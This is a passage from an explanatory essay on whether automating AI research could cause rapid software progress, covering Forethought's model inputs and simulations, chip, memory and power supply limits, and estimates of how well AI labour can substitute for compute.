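| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For every input except the distance, they spread the probability evenly over ratios, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. For the distance, they spread it evenly over the number of orders of magnitude. They estimated the distance from guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain.

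The initial speed-up depends on how much labour full automation adds. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as able as the person and thinking 30 times as fast, so labour rises 900-fold. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the larger number of researchers makes research 2.8 times as fast, and their faster thinking speeds it up a further 5.5 times, for a total speed-up of about 15 times.

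Forethought also draws on another paper's survey of five AI researchers. Their answers imply a software speed-up of about 10 times when they were asked about the total, and about 28 times when they were asked about each source of gain separately. Forethought chose a median of 8 times, lower than any of these, because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

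The median for p is λ times α, or 0.3. The authors know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

### How r came down to 1.2

The median of 1.2 matters most because it determines whether progress accelerates in the typical run. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

| Step | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
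| Double it | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds add further gains | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns will have worsened by the time AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

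The factor of two in the second row is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The 9/16 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months.

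The upward and downward steps nearly cancel, so the final figure is close to the starting one but much less certain. Without the doubling for more capable models, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the first day. Without the factor of 9/16, it would be about 2.1.

Forethought also estimates r for efficiency gains alone, leaving out new abilities. It puts r between 1 and 2 and concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even on this narrow measure. But the estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends on AI systems becoming better researchers as well as more numerous.

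A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gets a lower figure by making a larger cut for compute. It uses growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, and gives compute two thirds of the weight. The combined input then grows at about 1.15, so the returns to labour and compute together are just under 1. Labour has the remaining third of the weight, so the returns to labour alone are about 0.3.

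Forethought cuts r by only a quarter at this step because it also thinks near-frontier experiments matter most, and companies have not been able to run more of them as compute grew. Growing compute may therefore have contributed less to past progress than it seems. The forum post proposes testing such assumptions directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

### The median case

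With all four inputs at their medians, the ceiling is 88 doublings away and r starts at 1.2. It reaches 1 after a sixth of those doublings, or a little under two orders of magnitude. Working through the rule step by step gives this run:

| Doublings so far | Gain (orders of magnitude) | r | Time to the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 9 days | 4.7 months |
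| 30 | 3.8 | 0.79 | 12 days | 9 months |
| 40 | 5.0 | 0.65 | 27 days | 15 months |
| 50 | 6.3 | 0.52 | 113 days | 32 months |

The first year brings about 35 doublings, equal to nearly four and a half years of recent AI progress. The second brings about 11. The third brings about four, the same yearly rate as software progress before the burst. The sixtieth doubling would come more than 13 years after the start. So in practice the median run never gets near its ceiling, because progress becomes very slow with about a third of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude, still to go.

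At its fastest, software improves only a third faster than on the first day, so most of the extra speed comes from the eightfold jump when AI takes over the research. The feedback loop matters mainly because it keeps the pace from dropping. If the AI workforce stayed at its initial size, each doubling would take at least 19% longer than the last, and there would be about 11 doublings in the first year instead of 35.

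This makes the gap between Forethought and the sceptics look smaller in one respect. Erdil and Barnett expected a burst to end within an order of magnitude, and in the median run of Forethought's model, progress stops accelerating after about two. The two sides disagree much more about what happens next, because in Forethought's model software gains another two and a half orders of magnitude by the end of the first year, even as progress slows.

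### Comparison with a reactor pulse

A TRIGA pulse has a similar shape, releasing half of its energy after the power peaks. In the software model, r falls as software improves, and the pace peaks when r reaches 1. Software then doubles about 20 more times in the rest of the first year, compared with 15 before the peak.

After its peak, the pulse ends within a few hundredths of a second. Software progress instead tails off over years, because earlier gains persist and an r below 1 only makes each further doubling slower.

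The slowdown also builds more gradually in the software model than in a TRIGA reactor. A TRIGA loses the same reactivity for every joule released, and most of the joules come in the last few doublings before the peak, so the pulse looks almost exactly exponential until then. In the software model, r drops by the same amount with every doubling from the first, and after five doublings it would have fallen from 1.20 to 1.13. People watching closely could in principle see the slowdown coming, although nobody can yet measure r that precisely.

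The initial speed-up has the same role as the generation time in a pulse. Doubling it would halve the time in every row of the table and change no other column except the time to the next doubling. With a deadline, however, the speed-up also affects how many years of progress happen in one calendar year, because a run that starts slowly makes less progress in that year.

### What the simulations found

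Forethought ran the model many times, each time with randomly drawn values for the four inputs. It then counted how often a given amount of AI progress, measured at the recent rate, happened within a short period.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Software accounts for only half of recent AI progress, so making three years of AI progress through software alone would take six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. Three years is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and also between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

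Forethought also uses estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest what six years of progress might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems as capable as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end with 30 million that were far more capable than any expert and thought 120 times as fast as a person.

A rough calculation explains the two percentages in the first column. If r stayed at 1, the pace would never change, and fitting three years of progress into one would take an initial speed-up of 6. The median speed-up is a little higher than that, and r starts above 1 in 58% of draws, so the chance of three years of progress in one is slightly better than even. Ten years of progress in one also requires a ceiling at least ten orders of magnitude away, which happens in 60% of draws. An r above 1 and a ceiling that far away occur together in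 about 35% of draws. The chance of ten years of progress in one is only 18% because progress slows well before the ceiling, so r has to start some way above 1.

Changing r alone, with the other inputs at their medians, shows how wide the spread is:

| r at the start | Fastest doubling | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 days (the first) | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 9 days | 4.4 years |
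| 2.4 | 5 hours | 10.3 years |

All three values of r are well inside Forethought's range. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 would also allow anything from a modest spurt to most of a decade's progress in a year.

### Retraining and a gradual start

Software that doubles every five hours is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of the two main obstacles to a burst, along with the shortage of compute for experiments. They answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute.

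Forethought's variant of the model assumes that training time must halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and that the company gives up one doubling of software to shorten it. In a typical accelerating run, software doubles about five times before the pace doubles, and the variant raises this to six. The change also makes slowdowns gentler, because a company can let training runs lengthen again.

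Including retraining hardly changed the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57%, against 56% without retraining, and the chance of ten years was 19%, against 17%. These differences mean little, since the simulations without retraining gave 57% and 18% in the main results. But the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter indefinitely. A fixed minimum length would limit the fastest bursts, as Ord's minimum generation time does.

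A second variant lets AI take over research gradually. AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first, and its contribution grows for five years until it reaches the full speed-up. Compute grows 4,096-fold in that time and then stops. This variant starts earlier, when software is less advanced, so Forethought raised the median r to 1.7 and put the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away.

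| Progress at the recent rate | Main model, one year | Gradual start, one year | Main model, four months | Gradual start, four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 56% | 59% | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years or more | 17% | 32% | 12% | 24% |

The authors say that their broad conclusion holds in both variants. It does for three years of progress, but the chance of ten years of progress nearly doubles with a gradual start. They suggest that the higher inputs are responsible. Those inputs are meant to describe the same world as the main model's, but from an earlier date, so the size of the change shows that the 18% depends heavily on how they translated between the two sets of inputs.

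### How far to trust the numbers

The authors call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its figures. They don't model any particular way of improving software. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much ability as it has in the past, and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. A new kind of AI could make progress much faster than in any run of the model, but current methods could also stop producing gains soon after full automation. In reality, compute would probably keep growing, which would make a burst faster.

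They also warn that r might not fall steadily. Returns could stay near their starting value until software was within an order of magnitude of the ceiling. With r at 1.2 and the other inputs at their medians, software would then gain ten years' worth of progress in a little over ten months, compared with 4.4 years' worth in twelve months under the steady fall. Returns could also collapse early, perhaps because further gains needed experiments too large for the available chips. If r fell twice as fast, reaching zero after 5.5 orders of magnitude, the first year would bring a little over three years' worth of progress.

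Critics have objected that the ranges are too narrow for such uncertain quantities, especially the distance to the ceiling. Forethought guessed that a better learning algorithm than the brain's would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, and critics asked what ruled out 300 times or 3 million. They also worried that a long paper with simulations would make readers think Forethought had more evidence than it did.

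Davidson accepted much of the first point and said he had probably understated the uncertainty. He defended the simulations, arguing that the model's core is four lines of code and that anyone can change the inputs and see the results. When he raised the upper limit on the distance by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in that time hardly changed.

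The three-year result is therefore less vulnerable to this objection than the ten-year one. Few runs come near the ceiling in reaching three years, and they need only a large initial speed-up and an r that is not far below 1. Widening the range for r in both directions would make very large bursts and early fizzles more common, but the chance of r starting above 1 would still be only slightly above half.

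## The view that chips and energy would grow along with the burst

Forethought's model keeps the stock of chips fixed to isolate the effect of better software, but few people expect the stock to stay fixed in practice. AI systems that can do software research could also help design chips and later help run the factories that make them, and their earnings could pay for more chips and power stations. A burst would then increase its own supply of chips and energy, if it lasted long enough for them to arrive.

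### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips' circuits), so the same number of factories can produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

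Each loop produces more or better AI, which can then work on all three loops. Better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, some of whom can design chips. Better chips, in turn, speed up software experiments. The gains multiply, so twice as many chips, each twice as fast and running software twice as efficient, give eight times the effective compute.

Some feedback loops take longer than others. Training a new leading model takes about three months, although adjusting an existing model is quicker. Manufacturers need many months to bring a new chip technology into their factories and make a useful stock of chips, and they need years to build a new factory. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much chipmaking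 knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and running the factories would take advanced robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Forethought's chance that the loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Years | 80% |

Forethought gives the slower loops better chances. Its 65% estimate reflects the history of chips, where each doubling of research has produced roughly five doublings in the computing that a dollar buys. Its 80% estimate rests on the argument that doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, as long as raw materials last. Forethought puts the chance at 75% for the first two loops together and at 90% for all three. These estimates are judgements supported by a qualitative argument, and they leave out regulation and war.

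The essay describes three possible scenarios. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough to drive a burst, and progress speeds up slowly from about its 2020 to 2024 pace as robots expand the whole chip industry. In the bumpy one, a software burst stalls after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and the slower loops of chip technology and chip production take over later. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in the other two loops before the burst slows. Only a software burst is strictly a feedback burst, because the others also need more compute.

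### New fuel and late neutrons

The chip production loop resembles a reactor that makes some of its own fuel. The plutonium in such a reactor forms over days, far too slowly to affect a power surge. Even a breeder needs ten years or more to make enough extra fuel for a second reactor, and people have to process that fuel before it can be used. New chips would similarly need work by many people over several years before they could run more AI.

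Delayed neutrons are a better analogy for how the three loops would work together, because a reactor just above critical needs them for its power to grow, and they set the pace of that growth. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own, with r somewhat below 1, more and better chips could still push the whole system over the threshold. Progress would then speed up over years, because improving and adding chips takes years. This is Forethought's gradual scenario. If r is well above 1, the system is past the equivalent of prompt critical, and new chips make little difference in the first months.

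### How the loops add up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological loop between the research sectors. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more compute. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

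A simplified version shows how this works. The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, how fast they are, and how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose AI labour doubles. The larger workforce makes further progress in software, chip design and the wider economy, and each of these adds to AI labour again. Counted in doublings, the total return is roughly

total return = 1.4a + 5h + 0.6g

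where a, h and g are the shares of the work that AI does in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy. The 1.4 is Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, and the 5 is the historical figure for chips. The 0.6 comes from the share of wages in economic output, which is about 60%, and assumes that a constant fraction of output goes on buying chips. If the total is above 1, each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates. The total therefore works like k.

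If AI did the same share of the work everywhere, the total would be seven times that share and would pass 1 at about 14%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get 13% from the full model. They also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making ordinary goods. The ratio is about eight in the simplified version.

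Automation would speed up growth even below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. Similarly, in a pile of uranium below the critical point with a steady source of neutrons, the number of neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k), which rises steeply as k approaches 1.

Loops that are each too weak alone can pass the threshold together. Suppose AI does all software research, but r is only 0.7. If AI also does 5% of the work in chip research and in the rest of the economy, the total is 0.7 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.98, just short of the threshold. If it does 10% of each, the total rises to 1.26, mostly because of chip research.

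### The six-year simulation

In the paper's best-known result, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model economy reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the date at which the equations give an infinite value. Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to really happen. He treats a singularity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

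The 13% threshold and the six years both assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If it is lower, the tasks that only people can do hold back growth however many AI workers there are. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, but that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They do not claim that it will, and they say an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

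The economic loop's assumption about money matters more for the question of fixed stocks. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition so that the compute added each year rises in proportion to output, so if output is 10% higher, companies install 10% more new compute. They leave these economic loops out of their main calibration because they expect them to be slower than the software loop.

A delay between paying for chips and receiving them matters little early in the burst but a great deal near its end. Suppose AI labour takes 18 months to double, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into six years. The first four take a little over four years, which leaves time to build some factories. The ninth and all later doublings happen in the last seven months, and the ninth itself takes 55 days. By then, new chips could help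 only if they arrived within weeks of being paid for.

### How fast chips are arriving

The supply of AI chips is already growing very fast without a burst. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. It also estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

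A stock cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it. If the additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth will then settle towards 2.5-fold. Even if the industry stopped increasing its output, the stock would grow by well over half in the following year, because recent additions are so large compared with everything before them. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

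Better designs account for part of the growth in computing power. Broadcom, which helps produce Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled, because the newer chips are also about a fifth more powerful on average. The chip technology loop would produce this kind of gain, which can come without new factories. But the designs behind that quarter's gain were finished long before.

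Money could also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined did. That share cannot keep multiplying for many more years. Once it stops rising, purchases of computing power could grow only as fast as the economy plus gains in chips' computing power per dollar, and the economic loop would have to drive the growth that rising investment drives now.

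### What more money buys

The memory chip market in 2026 is a test of how quickly more spending produces more hardware. AI processors depend on large amounts of DRAM, the main kind of working memory in computers. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, so customers paid roughly four and a half times as much per bit.

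It is unclear whether the 4% is growth over the previous year or the previous quarter. If it is quarterly, and every quarter grew at that rate, shipments would have grown by 17% over the year. Either way, buyers spent nearly five times as much money and got at most about 17% more memory. In the economic loop of the NBER model, that spending would have bought nearly five times the supply.

AI companies have still obtained more memory by outbidding other buyers. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM this year. At that share, buying the rest of the supply would give them at most 43% more memory.

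High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit next to an AI processor, is the part of the market in shortest supply. A Samsung executive expects it to take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint forecasts that DRAM makers will expand their total capacity by about half between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. These figures imply that output of high-bandwidth memory will grow about 1.8-fold in 2027. That is slower than the 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity, so either designers will have to get more computing out of each bit of memory or the growth in AI chips will slow.

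Easing the memory chip shortage depends on new factories, and Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* gives 2028 as the earliest date for them. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. The South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, and one of its new plants, a $13 billion project, will not start production until that year, according to Root.cz's Czech news report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

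These forecasts come mostly from companies that sell memory, which gain when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts. The chairman of Transcend, another Taiwanese memory company, thinks prices may soon level off. Still, manufacturers have reason to build cautiously, because the memory market has a history of swinging between shortage and glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility that the present shortage will end in overcapacity. Manufacturers now ask some customers to sign contracts of up to five years and pay 25 to 30% in advance, which moves part of that risk onto the buyers.

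Other parts of the supply chain can expand faster. In 2023 and 2024 the main bottleneck for AI chips was *advanced packaging*, the step that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does most of this work, and it roughly doubled its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. A packaging line is much simpler to build than a factory that prints chips.

### Power and buildings

The 15 million H100 equivalents of early 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. According to OpenAI's figures, its data centres tripled their power capacity in each of the last two years, while its computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more with each watt. If the same ratio of three to four holds worldwide, a 2.7-fold increase in compute in 2026 would raise power needs from 10 gigawatts to about 20. The extra 10 gigawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear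 reactors.

So far the industry has found the power it needs. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI converted an old factory in Memphis and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there after about four months, partly on portable gas turbines. A company can move this quickly when the building, the turbines and the chips already exist, but new supply takes longer. A gas-fired power station usually takes two or three years to build once the turbines are on order, and the last two nuclear reactors completed in the United States took about ten years each. New American power stations have also typically waited several years to connect to the grid.

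Electricity does not help much without chips. Forethought expects an acceleration that depends on factories and power stations to favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, including China. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with plenty of coal and wind power, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Chips already installed

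AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers and could switch those to research in days. If a company splits its chips equally between the two, moving all of them to research doubles its research compute, which is equal to about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. But it would lose the income that pays for new chips, so this one-off gain works against the economic loop. Some chips bought to serve customers are poorly suited to training large models, although they could still run AI researchers.

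The potential gain is larger across the industry, because the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could multiply its compute by ten by gaining the use of all of them, which equals about two and a half years of growth. It would need contracts, mergers or a government's help, any of which could take months. The leading companies are already increasing their share, and OpenAI's compute has recently grown faster than the world's.

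Chan and colleagues estimate that, even without such a move, one leading company's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI matched those researchers at today's running costs.

### How long the stocks count as fixed

New chips would help a burst like the one in the median run of Forethought's software model, but they would not determine how far it went. In that run, software doubles about a dozen times in the first four months. At recent rates, the world's stock of chips would grow by 35 to 50% over the same four months, which Forethought estimates is equivalent to a little over one doubling of software. Over the first year, software doubles about 35 times, and growth in compute would add the equivalent of about four more doublings.

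New chips matter far more if the sceptics are right that compute holds research back. With r at 1, an elasticity of 0.7 and unlimited AI labour, research speeds up at most fivefold. That limit is proportional to the compute available for experiments, so it rises as chips arrive. The table compares a fixed stock of compute with one that grows 2.5-fold a year. Both cases start, as before, with software efficiency tripling every year.

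| Gain in software efficiency | Chips fixed | Chips growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 66 days | 61 days |
| 10 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 18 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 182 years | 5.6 years |

The new chips hardly affect the first doubling, but they shorten the wait for a hundredfold gain by 15 years. If supply grew only 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain would still take about five years. The very long times in the sceptics' calculation therefore depend on the assumption that no new chips are made. With growing supply, software in this example stays about a year ahead of its old trend until it has improved a hundredfold. It then loses that lead, because in the long run it can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

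For a burst lasting a few months, the stocks are therefore close to fixed, apart from chips that companies move from other work. Over a year they grow two- or threefold, but on a schedule that companies set earlier, when they placed orders and began construction. The memory market suggests that even a very large amount of extra spending would add little to that growth within the year. Factories and power stations funded by a burst could begin to open after two or three years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops outside software would take five to 20 years to have their full effect.

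Forethought's rapid scenario assumes that much more capable AI finds faster ways to build, which would shorten these times. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double their numbers within days, so nature already copies computing machinery, in the form of their brains, that fast. It concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can. Until AI shortens construction in practice, nearly all the chips that arrive during a year-long burst will have been ordered before it began.

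## Whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute

Nearly all the chips that arrive during a short burst would already be on order, so the size of the burst depends on how well extra AI researchers can replace extra experiments. Erdil and Barnett think the researchers would be a poor replacement, while Davidson thinks they would be a fairly good one. They disagree about σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for experiments, and above all about whether it is below 1. Nobody had estimated σ from data on AI companies until 2025.

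### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what laboratories bought as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace people with compute will respond by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. If companies always choose the cheapest mix for the research they want to do, then

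ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/q) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and q is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, compute per employee also doubles. At σ = 2 it rises fourfold, and at σ = 0.5 it rises by 41%.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Each laboratory in each year counts as one observation. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, although the periods they list add up to 25. Few of the numbers are public, so they had to piece them together:

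| Quantity | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a company database | Includes staff who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models | Repeats the last figure in years without a major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies one press report on OpenAI in 2024 to every laboratory and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts and salary websites | Much of it is estimated |
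| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each laboratory probably used | The mix of chips is partly guesswork |

They made two estimates. The first treats research compute as the input and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for mistakes in the underlying data. At that σ, compute per employee rises sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute, and plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

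The second estimate uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, calculated by dividing research compute by the size of the largest training runs. It gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for errors in the data. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

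### Why the two estimates disagree

Both estimates start from the same trend, a fall in wages as a share of what laboratories spend on research. The price of a given amount of computation also fell steeply. If computation is what matters, laboratories shifted their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can easily replace labour. But training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If full-size experiments are what matter, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them even as their price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them.

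Whitfill and Wu think the first estimate rests on better data. However, if the first version of the equation were correct, adding the size of training runs should not change σ, yet it moved σ from 2.58 to about zero.

The second estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always one third of training compute, so the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run is the same in every year. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

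The one-third figure is doubtful. Epoch AI's estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs implies that experiments used about nine times as much. One critic pointed out that the research compute Whitfill and Wu assign to OpenAI would have cost about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would only change the constant in the equation and would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates.

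Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Version | σ, using research compute | σ, using full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels in place of laboratories' own | 2.77 | 0.13 |

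The last row guards against a hidden cause, such as researchers becoming more productive, that might have raised both wages and compute use. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column but generous to the left-hand one, since 0.89 is below 1 and implies a maximum speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, though, that maximum would be about 325 times the present pace, compared with about 5 times at Erdil and Barnett's σ of 0.7.

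If Davidson is right that better software makes experiments cheaper, the real price of an experiment has fallen further than rental prices have. The first estimate of σ would then also change, falling from 2.58 towards 1 but not below it, because the same shift towards compute would be a response to a larger fall in price.

Even perfect data from these years would include nothing like a burst, because laboratories hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, and none multiplied its labour a hundredfold on a fixed stock of chips. The calculation also treats all employees as equivalent, so it cannot show what cleverer or faster researchers would do.

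### What researchers expect from less compute

Another approach is to ask researchers. In a survey that Patel raised with Erdil and Besiroglu, the respondents guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress.

If doubling both labour and compute doubles research, a guess about how much less compute would slow research also implies how much more labour would speed it up. The guess here is that a laboratory with its normal staff and a thirtieth of its chips would progress at a third of its usual pace. Multiplying both its staff and chips by 30 gives a laboratory with 30 times the normal staff and the normal number of chips. Its progress would be 30 times a third, or ten times the usual pace. The table compares this with the standard formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

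| σ | Progress with a tenth of the compute | Progress with a thirtieth | Speed with 30 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 6% | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 24% | 10% | 3.1 times |
| 0.83 | 28% | 14% | 4.1 times |
| 1 | 32% | 18% | 5.5 times |
| 2.58 | 46% | 39% | 11.7 times |
| Researchers' guess | just under half, if the pattern is smooth | 33% | 10 times |

The researchers' guess rules out the sceptics' σ of 0.7 only if compute and labour have equal weight. In that case, the cut in compute would leave the researchers with only a tenth of their usual progress. If compute has a weight of 18% instead of 50%, σ = 0.7 fits the guess exactly, and the maximum speed-up is about 53 times. A σ of 1 also fits if compute has a weight of about a third, and then the speed-up has no maximum. The guess covers only one cut in compute, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

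Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) rely on similar guesses in *Takeoff Forecast*, the technical supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. They assume that training compute stops growing and estimate how much faster software would improve at each stage of automation. They think AI that codes as well as the best human programmer, but far faster and in many copies, would speed up coding about a hundredfold but software progress as a whole only about fivefold, because it would still take time to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. For AI that also matches the best human researchers, they estimate a 25-fold overall speedup, based mostly on surveys about hypothetical situations. On one reading, the survey answers imply that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make about 37% of their usual progress, a lower figure than in the survey Patel described.

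Their median forecast puts about a year between the coding system and one far better than people at every mental task, but the range extends past 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who imagined the same 900-fold rise in research labour that Forethought's model assumes. According to Forethought, most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. They were more optimistic about how much extra insight AI labour could extract.

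These guesses depend heavily on how the question is worded. Forethought set the initial speed-up in its model using survey answers that came to about 10 times under one wording and about 28 times under another. With 900 times the labour and equal weights, 10 times corresponds to σ = 0.83 and 28 times to σ = 0.99. Changing the wording alone therefore shifts the implied σ across nearly the whole range from 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considers most likely.

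The surveys are still evidence that researchers do not regard experiments as strictly indispensable, since someone who thought σ was zero would have answered that a thirtieth of the compute means a thirtieth of the progress. But Erdil's objection applies here too, because a guess about one researcher's compute is weak evidence about the whole field.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

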